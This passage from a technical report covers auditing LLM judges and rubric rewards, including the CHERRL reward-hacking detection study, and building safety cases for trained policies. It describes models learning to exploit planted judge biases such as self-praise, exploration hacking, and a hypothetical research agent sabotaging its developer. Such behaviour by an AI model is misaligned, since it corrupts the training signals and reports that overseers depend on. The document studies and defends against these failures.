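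#### What a sample chosen by score leaves out

An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring replies will find undeserved rewards but miss good replies that scored badly. Judges make both kinds of mistake. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges overlooking stated requirements and inventing new ones. In one case, the rubric required text in Chinese, but the judge rewarded English because it matched the user's prompt.

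Wrong verdicts can also cancel out, leaving the total score correct. A reply that deserves a yes only on g1 should earn 0.5. If the judge answers no on g1 and yes on both g2 and g3, the reply still earns 0.5, though all three verdicts are wrong. Replies that use a trick to earn one moderately weighted criterion may also never appear among the top scores. For these reasons, some of the sample should be random.

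### CHERRL: planting a bias and looking for it in the logs

To find out whether an audit can detect reward hacking, researchers need training runs in which they know when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One judge scores each reply against the rubric. A second judge looks for a single planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The training reward is

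reward = rubric score + 0.5b.

Wang and colleagues tested four planted biases: *lexical* (particular words or phrases, such as "feel free"), *tone* (warm or blessing phrases), *self-praise* and *format* (a three-part structure). They paired each bias with each of two datasets, one of everyday instructions and one of medical questions, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO in each of the eight settings.

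They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus is large enough and the planted feature is common enough among nearly perfect scores. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range. Six of the eight settings showed hacking.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
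|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | – | Not tested |
| Medical | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| Medical | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| Medical | Format | None | – | Not tested |

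The damage was sometimes large. On HealthBench, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, while the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. Two settings showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that it would have needed longer training to appear there, because the planted features are rare in those kinds of reply.

#### Why some biases surface early

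The *odds ratio*, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds of finding the planted feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. If self-praise appears in 20% of good answers (odds of 1 to 4) and in a third of the rest (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio is 0.5. Within each dataset, onset is earlier when the ratio is higher. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces good answers, so any feature that often accompanies them spreads too.

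This rests on only six runs, and another experiment in the same paper weakens it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the format bias on instructions had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on medical questions, but a much later onset (step 316 against 133, and 262 against 70). These figures contradict their claim that the relationship holds for every size of bonus, at least across datasets. The relationship may still help an auditor decide which biases to look for first.

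Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the format bias. The untrained model produced that bias's three-part structure only 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

#### How well the agent found the onset

Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading logs, computing statistics and running code. It looks for a feature that has become more common, measures it at several checkpoints, and narrows down when the rise began. Its best version cost about five cents per run and was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate there was still within the range of possible onsets. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which looked at fixed checkpoints one at a time, missed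 three of the six runs.

The agent received each prompt and reply, the training step, the rubric text and the total score, but no verdicts on individual criteria. It could therefore date a change in style but not identify which criterion needed repair. It sometimes got the cause wrong even when its date was nearly right. One version of the agent placed the start of medical self-praise one step early but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template.

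In CHERRL, a full record would make the bonus easy to find because it is added outside the rubric, so replaying the criteria would leave an unexplained 0.5. But a real judge's bias affects the verdicts themselves. If self-praise makes the judge answer yes on g1, the replay will still match the reward. The auditor could still compare the pass rate on g1 for replies with and without self-praise, then read some of the passes. CHERRL doesn't test whether an agent with this information would do better.

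The evaluation also did not measure false alarms, because it left out the two runs without hacking. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) shows why they matter. A language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models, and found them in 69 of 72 runs. But 60% of its checkable reports failed when tested against the prediction model, though some of these described real but small effects. It also reported more problems in clean models (17.3 per run) than in flawed ones (10.0). An ordinary script written for the audit found the planted flaw in all 24 models.

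Human auditors can also use the agent's search method. Wang and colleagues recommend three pieces of evidence for a feature's onset: checkpoints where the feature is rare, a period in which it becomes more common, and later checkpoints where it still earns reward. In an exploratory trial, an agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and put an onset at step 631 instead of 116. An auditor who reads only the latest high-scoring replies risks the same mistake.

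### Does a readable rule help people find errors?

Much of the case for written rules assumes that people who can read a rule will notice when something is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the classic experiments on this assumption, in which 3,800 participants estimated New York flat prices with help from a formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could also see the formula's weights.

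People who saw a formula with just two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The extra detail probably distracted them. When the researchers added a note that a flat was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first.

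Rules written in temporal logic have been no easier for people to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. With three possible answers to choose from, people were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules, so they did well on valid ones and badly on those that allowed a loss. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that call such rules interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

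Newer studies have mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see inside a model that predicts bike demand averaged slightly smaller errors than people who couldn't (108.75 against 115.90), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

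*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agree with a model's answer examine its reasoning less. Those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who saw flawless reasoning. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, which suggests that a missing criterion is hard to notice by reading a rubric.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), one way of presenting a fact-checking assistant raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. Other presentations raised accuracy more when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

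An auditor should read the reply, answer g1 and record the answer before the screen shows the judge's verdict, because seeing the verdict first may sway the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions. When the model was wrong, 61% adopted its suggestion. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

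A team can estimate how many errors its auditors catch by planting wrong verdicts among the real ones. Suppose it adds 20 wrong verdicts to 300 real ones, and the auditors catch 14 of the 20 but find no errors among the real verdicts. Their catch rate is about 70%, so the upper limit on the real error rate rises from about 1% to about 1%/0.7, or 1.4%. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 46%, which would put the limit above 2%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Planting a reply that says "wait until morning" tests very little if the replies the judge actually gets wrong are polite, well organised and mention the ambulance in the last line.

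## Building a safety argument from verified rules and tested judges

A team deciding whether to continue training must work out what it can conclude from its proofs about the rules, measured error rates and audit samples. Safety-critical industries handle such decisions with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for development as well as deployment. Development includes training, so a safety case can include an argument about a reward.

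*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a way to join a proof about the rules to measurements of the predicates:

1. If the predicates satisfy an assumption A, the rules guarantee a property P.
2. The predicates satisfy A.
3. Therefore the whole reward satisfies P.

The transfer principle is the special case in which A requires only that verdicts be permitted. Any stronger assumption needs separate support for step 2. Zheng and colleagues stress that a guarantee about one component is meaningful only if its assumptions are supported.

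### The argument for the parcel robot

Let P be "the machine never gives a reward for a failed or unsafe delivery". Let A be "the detectors report no false pick-up or delivery and miss no red-light crossing". The one-sided proof for example B establishes step 1. Step 2 is false because real detectors make mistakes, so the engineer replaces it with two error rates.

Suppose people label complete runs from a frozen policy and conclude that false pick-ups or deliveries occur in at most 2% of runs, and missed crossings in at most 1%. The proof shows that the machine rewards a bad delivery only if at least one of these errors occurred in that run. At most 2% + 1% = 3% of runs contain such an error, so P fails in at most 3% of runs. This bound holds even if the errors are correlated, because any overlap only reduces the share of runs with an error.

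Like the earlier 5% bound, the 3% is a share of all runs, so the share of rewards that are undeserved could be higher.

The two limits come from a sample, so either could be wrong. To be 95% confident in the total, the engineer can set each limit with 97.5% confidence. For the 1% limit, this takes 368 labelled runs without a missed crossing. For the 2% limit, it takes 183 labelled runs without a false pick-up or delivery. The same runs can count towards both.

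| Step | Claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code applies the table of example B | A test of all 16 cases, and replay of every logged reward | An edit to the reward code |
| 2 | If A holds in a run, so does P | The one-sided proof | A changed rule |
| 3 | False pick-ups or deliveries occur in at most 2% of runs | Labelled runs from the current policy | A changed p or d detector, a policy update, new surroundings |
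| 4 | Missed crossings occur in at most 1% of runs | The same runs, checked against traffic-light logs | A changed r detector, a policy update, new surroundings |
| 5 | The labels are right | Agreement between labellers who worked separately | A changed definition of p, d or r |
| 6 | P fails in at most 3% of runs | Adding the limits in steps 3 and 4 | Anything that voids an earlier step |

A new r detector invalidates step 4, but the proof and the limit on false pick-ups and deliveries still hold if the policy stays frozen. Zheng and colleagues list this among the benefits of dividing up an argument. A team that updates one learned component may not have to verify the rest again if the new component meets the same written requirements.

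A policy update invalidates steps 3 and 4 even if the reward stays the same. Changing a rule can invalidate more of the argument. For example, the rule that allows only one pick-up makes missed pick-ups matter too, so A needs another condition, which nobody has measured. The new rule will also change what the policy learns, so the old error rates will be out of date after the next update.

### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

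An engineer who writes the assumption A by hand may forget a condition or require more than the rules need. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the assumption from the conventional parts of a system, without analysing the neural network.

Their case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. A controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The method has four steps:

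1. Check the controller and a model of the plane's movement with perfect estimates. A failure here would be a fault in the conventional parts, and the case study had none.
2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and find every way in which the plane can break a safety rule.
3. Work backwards from each failure to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
4. Forbid those estimates. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*, which a network satisfies exactly when the whole system is safe.

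The weakest assumption allows many mistakes. In the simplest version, the network can give nine estimates. When the plane is right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such conditions to test and train networks, because the conditions don't require every estimate to be correct.

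Păsăreanu and colleagues think it is infeasible to prove formally that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the network is large and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. So step 2 of the assume-guarantee argument remains unproved here too. Instead, they compute a stricter assumption that involves only the estimates, and a monitor can check it while the plane is moving. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and plane has 99 states and this assumption has 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

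The monitor stops the system when the network violates the assumption, which keeps the modelled plane safe. But Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly with the more accurate of two networks.

#### The weakest assumption for a reward

For the parcel robot, an engineer can run two copies of the reward machine side by side, one on the true labels and one on the verdicts. P fails only if the copy that reads verdicts reaches Accepting when the other copy has not. Working backwards from that failure shows that A is stronger than necessary. For example, a false yes on p at step 2 does not make P fail if the robot actually picks up the parcel at step 5 and every other verdict is right.

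Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelled runs contain a false pick-up or delivery, but only 4 of those 20 earn an undeserved reward. The weakest assumption then fails in 0.4% of runs because of these errors, while assumption A fails in 2%. But the weakest assumption is almost a restatement of P, so testing it amounts to counting undeserved rewards. With the stronger assumption A, the engineer can measure each detector separately and find which one needs repair.

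A monitor for a reward can't work from the verdicts alone. In the taxiing system, the controller's commands determine where the plane goes next, so some sequences of estimates are safe even if every estimate is wrong. For example, a plane that starts on the line stays there as long as the estimates keep the controller steering straight. The reward machine's verdicts have no such effect on the real parcel. Any sequence of verdicts that earns a reward could come from a run with no delivery, so only sequences that earn nothing guarantee P. A useful monitor needs other information, such as the customer's signature or the traffic light's log.

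### Contracts that combine proofs and tests

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that builds this kind of argument for robots and vehicles. Each component has a *contract*, a pair of temporal-logic formulas that state what the component assumes and what it guarantees. There are three ways to support a contract:

- a proof that the program Lean has checked
- tests in a simulator, which give a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds
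- an assumption with a stated probability, for example from a sensor's manufacturer.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For the parcel robot, that is 0.98 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.97, which matches the 3% limit on failures. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which requires independent evidence. The parcel robot's two limits aren't independent because they come from the same runs. But each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, which still gives at least 95% confidence in both.

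One case study is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading.

Both sensor guarantees apply in 35% of the simulated situations. Vin and colleagues covered these with the guarantees and a proof about the median, and spent all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system without the guarantees gave 91.55% in the same time, which the divided argument exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second case study, of a drone flying in wind, the guarantees covered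 53% of situations and the result rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

An engineer could divide the robot's crossings in the same way. If some traffic lights broadcast their colour by radio, the reward could use the broadcast at those crossings and people could spend their labelling time on the others.

These percentages depend on the simulator and on the assumed guarantees. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In the emergency-brake study, they simulated the three distance sensors by adding errors to the true distance, so no neural network estimated distance from camera images.

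### What changes when a policy trains against the predicate

TaxiNet's mistakes can send a plane off course, but they don't teach the controller to cause more of them. A reward judge's mistakes can teach the policy to do that. The limit in step 4 depends on two things, and the policy controls one of them:

share of runs with a missed crossing = share with a red crossing × share of those that the detector misses.

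The red-light detector from the earlier example missed 10 of 20 red crossings in a sample of 1,000 crossings. If each run has one crossing, it misses a red crossing in 1% of runs. It passes the test in step 4 despite missing half of all red crossings, because the current policy seldom crosses on red. An undetected red crossing saves time and incurs no penalty, so training may make such crossings more common. If the robot crosses on red in 20% of runs, the same detector misses a red crossing in 10% of runs, and the limit on P rises from 3% to 12%.

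The engineer should therefore also set a limit on the share of real red crossings that the detector misses, and use staged crossings to check that the detector stays within it. The share missed doesn't depend on how often the policy crosses on red, but it can rise if the policy learns to cross where the camera has a poor view of the light.

For the plane, the weakest assumption lists the mistakes that the network can safely make. For a reward, it can also help testers find mistakes that training may reinforce, because the mistakes it forbids are the ones that earn reward. Testers should look for those first, even if none has appeared in the labelled runs.

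Keeping the limits up to date also takes a lot of labelling. Repeating the 368-run check at 20 checkpoints would require 7,360 labelled runs, and between checkpoints the 3% would be only an estimate. Responding to a doubtful run is easier in training than on a taxiway. If a monitor with independent information flags a training run as doubtful, the program can withhold the reward, which loses some training data but doesn't leave a plane stranded.

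### A sound reward does not make a safe robot

P is a statement about rewards, so a robot that crosses on red in half of its runs still satisfies P if it earns no reward in those runs.

The best policy for a sound reward can also be unsafe. Suppose the detectors are perfect, so the machine never rewards an unsafe delivery. A careful route takes 20 steps longer than a hurried one, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the delay multiplies the value of a delivery by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The hurried route ends in a red-light crossing in 10% of runs and earns nothing in those runs, so its expected value on the same scale is 0.9. Training therefore favours the hurried route.

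A penalty of 1 for each crossing on red would lower the hurried route's value to about 0.8, just below the careful route's. But a route with a 1% risk of crossing on red would still be worth about 0.98. The engineer has to decide separately how often the robot may cross on red, then measure how often it does.

Even if the best policy for the reward is safe, training may produce a different one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *reward misspecification*, where the reward doesn't match the developer's intentions, from *goal misgeneralisation*, where the system stops following the intended objective in new surroundings. Suppose the training streets are always busy, and the robot learns to cross when the cars beside it move off. Every reward it receives may be correct, but in a quiet district it may follow a single car through a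 red light, and no check of the reward would have revealed this.

#### Testing the policy in AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety argument during development. Its six stages are safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment.

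Developers design the reward in the fourth stage, so the parcel robot's argument belongs there. In the fifth stage, a separate team tests the trained policy against a plan that the developers haven't seen. Imrie and colleagues emphasise that this team must look beyond the reward, especially at situations that may be unsafe. In the sixth, the team checks the whole system. For instance, a delivery vehicle might have earned a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could endanger its cargo.

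They demonstrate the stages on a simulated delivery vehicle. Its reward increases as it approaches the goal, and it loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle. The developers' tests appeared to meet all three requirements. The verification team then added trials in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
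|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed the first two requirements in the harder trials, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. The result for unsafe zones is more convincing than the one for success rate. The 57.6% success rate comes from 250 trials, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 64%, and that includes the required 60%. The developers' 60.2% comes from 1,000 trials, but its interval of roughly 57% to 63% also extends below 60%, so their tests don't firmly establish that the vehicle passed. The wording of the step requirement suggests that the vehicle must stay within 20 steps on every mission, which an average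 of 15.9 steps doesn't show.

The printed formulas need the same checks as any other rules. The reward is a progress term minus a cost, but the costs are printed as −0.1 and −10, so subtracting them as written *adds* 10 for hitting the obstacle. Two of the formal requirements also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The code was probably right, since the vehicle learned to avoid most collisions and the reported results make sense. But because printed formulas can differ from the code, step 1 of the robot's argument requires tests of the code itself.

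### Safety cases for training advanced AI

Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument for a much more capable system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. In training, two AI systems debate a question and a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner, which determines their rewards. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
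2. At such a point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of wrong answers.

An argument about a reward's soundness supports the second claim, that the game rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out over training, but they worry about systematic ones. A trick that reliably fools a judge causes systematic errors, which won't average out.

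The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Buhl and colleagues suggest several methods and point out that thorough exploration is much more useful when the reward is right. If the reward is wrong, exploration may only help the policy find mistakes that earn high reward.

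The fourth claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, where the worst harm from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next training round, is small compared with what is at stake. Offline research that people check before using may meet this condition, but a robot in traffic doesn't, because a single crossing on red can kill someone before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet, even for their research agent.

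Companies have begun to apply safety cases to training. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Some recommendations directly concern the reward, such as checking training datasets for flaws and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Others are meant to preserve evidence, such as storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star", and limited the guidelines to training.

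OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced a safety case process by November. The process requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, when the model's alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies more heavily on isolating the model and monitoring what it does.

Isolation and monitoring can limit the damage from a bad reward only if they don't fail for the same reason as the reward. The parcel robot could have a separate switch that stops its wheels at a red light. If the switch uses the same camera-based red-light detector as the reward, both fail when the detector misses a light. A switch that uses the traffic light's radio signal would still work when the camera fails.

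### The case for and against partial arguments

The best reason to write out the robot's argument is that people can then dispute specific claims. If an auditor finds a reward for a parcel that never arrived, the record shows whether the machine departed from its own table (step 1) or the d detector reported a false delivery (step 3). If neither seems to have happened, the auditor can check the labels next. The team can also use the argument to see which tests to repeat after a change. Buhl and colleagues use their sketch in a similar way, leaving boxes for evidence empty where nobody knows how to support a claim.

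The strongest objection is that the proof covers only the easy part, the rules, while all of the 3% comes from the measured detectors. If a policy update makes false deliveries ten times as common, the conclusion is no longer reliable, even though the proof is still valid. Readers who see a formal proof in the table may trust the whole argument more than its weakest step justifies.

Dividing the argument doesn't always give a tighter limit either. If the engineer has 368 labelled runs and none contains an undeserved reward, a direct count limits the failure rate of P to about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The divided argument gives a limit of 3% from the same data. Its limit is looser because it adds up errors that might never have led to a reward. However, counting those errors can reveal a faulty detector before it causes an undeserved reward. Since both calculations use the same labels, a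 team can report both.

Dividing the argument improved ScenicProver's numbers because it could then assume that some sensors were accurate instead of testing them. The improvement therefore depends on those assumptions being true. If the emergency brake failed in 5% of the situations supposedly covered by the sensor guarantees, the true success rate could be 0.35 × 5%, or 1.75 percentage points, below the reported limit. That is more than half of the three-point improvement, and a proof checker would still accept every proof.
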